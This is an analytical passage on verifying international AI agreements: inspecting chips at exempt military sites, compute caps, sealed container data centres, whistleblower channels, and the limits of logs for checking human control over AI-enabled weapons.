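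Small breaches are hard to find even without an exemption. The PLA laboratory's 2025 tender sought 16 chips. If that many were breaking the rule in a data centre of 34,000 chips, 300 random checks would have a 13% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to check about 5,800 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

### Ways to limit what exempt sites can do

A treaty could cap the number of chips at exempt sites. The more of a country's chips inspectors can account for elsewhere, the less computing is left for secret work. Harack and colleagues consider a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's hardware, and leave it to governments to decide whether they could accept leaving the other 20% unseen. If the state had a million chips, 200,000 would be unseen, enough to fill nearly six data centres of 34,000 chips each. A cap of 1,000 chips would be much stricter but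 would require a very accurate registry. If the registry missed 1% of the million, the state would have 10,000 unrecorded chips, ten times the cap.

Inspectors could also stay outside an exempt site and measure what crosses its boundary. A power meter would let them estimate the most computing the site could be doing, but the actual amount could be well below that, because some chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as others with the same power. Monitoring the data links would show how much information entered and left. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors would not know the full meaning of that information even if they could read all of it.

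Harack and colleagues propose that armed forces use a data centre in a shipping container. Both governments would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and seal the container. The host could then move it to a secret location, while equipment inside kept reporting on the chips' work and on any tampering. This would protect the location better than an ordinary inspection, but a rival might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and watching when the sensors reacted. Engineers could not replace a broken chip without bringing the container back for inspection, and a military unit that needed radio silence would have to cut off these reports. Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative", and it seems more suitable for a rear base in peacetime than for forces in combat.

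They also recommend a simpler measure, which is for governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites so that inspectors can visit them without seeing the sites. The United States plans to do the opposite by putting data centres on Army bases and inside SCIFs.

Another option is to apply the rules only to very large training runs. A project that needs thousands of chips for months would be hard to fit inside an exempt site with a low cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on limiting training compute, partly because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. But Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split a large run across several smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same computing, so governments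 would have to keep revising the limit.

This is the most practical of the options, mainly because it does not cover most military AI. An army could still download a model, adapt it on a few dozen chips and use it to rank targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

States could instead rely on national technical means to watch sites that inspectors can't enter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on these means because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection. But Harack and colleagues think espionage is unlikely to provide reliable, continuing knowledge of all the computing in a rival's data centres.

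*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding challenge inspections at sites suspected of exceeding a compute limit. The chemical weapons treaty allows such inspections, though they have never been used. But a state that had negotiated an exemption for a site would probably insist that the exemption covered challenge inspections too.

The last option is to protect insiders who report a breach. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and would meet inspectors regularly. They could report anonymously and might receive a reward. This needs no new technology, and large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its early Gemini models. But a military team that adapts an existing model could be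 much smaller, and the state can choose its members for their loyalty.

Secrecy laws are a bigger obstacle. The lawful channels for American whistleblowers do not cover disclosures to Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese or Russian engineer who gave military secrets to a foreign inspector would risk prosecution for espionage or treason. The treaty would have to make one narrow kind of disclosure legal, and the engineer would have to trust the government to honour that exemption.

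### Why AI in weapons is beyond these methods

Once someone has trained a small model, a soldier can copy it onto a drone without using a data centre at all. Harack and colleagues examine four ways in which a state might show that such a weapon obeyed a rule:

- **Limit what the AI controls.** Inspectors could confirm that the onboard AI has no way to fire the weapon, but a remote computer could still send the order.
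- **Limit the onboard computer.** A computer that is too weak for full autonomy can't provide it, but better software may later need less computing.
- **Approve the model.** Inspectors could test a model and watch engineers install it, but a unit could load another one after they left.
- **Check the logs later.** The weapon could record its decisions for a neutral body to examine after the fighting, perhaps years later.

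The first two seem technically possible, but almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states may refuse the inspections. The third depends on hardware that is not known to exist. Logs need no speculative technology, but checking them automatically would require turning the law of armed conflict into tests a computer can run, and human examiners would learn about the state's operations and equipment.

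Even a complete log could not show whether the person who approved a target had thought about the decision, which is part of what a rule on human control is meant to ensure. In the case of the school in Minab, a log could show whether Maven recommended the target, who approved it and how long the file was open. But an officer who approved every recommendation without thinking could leave the same record as one who had checked each target and agreed.
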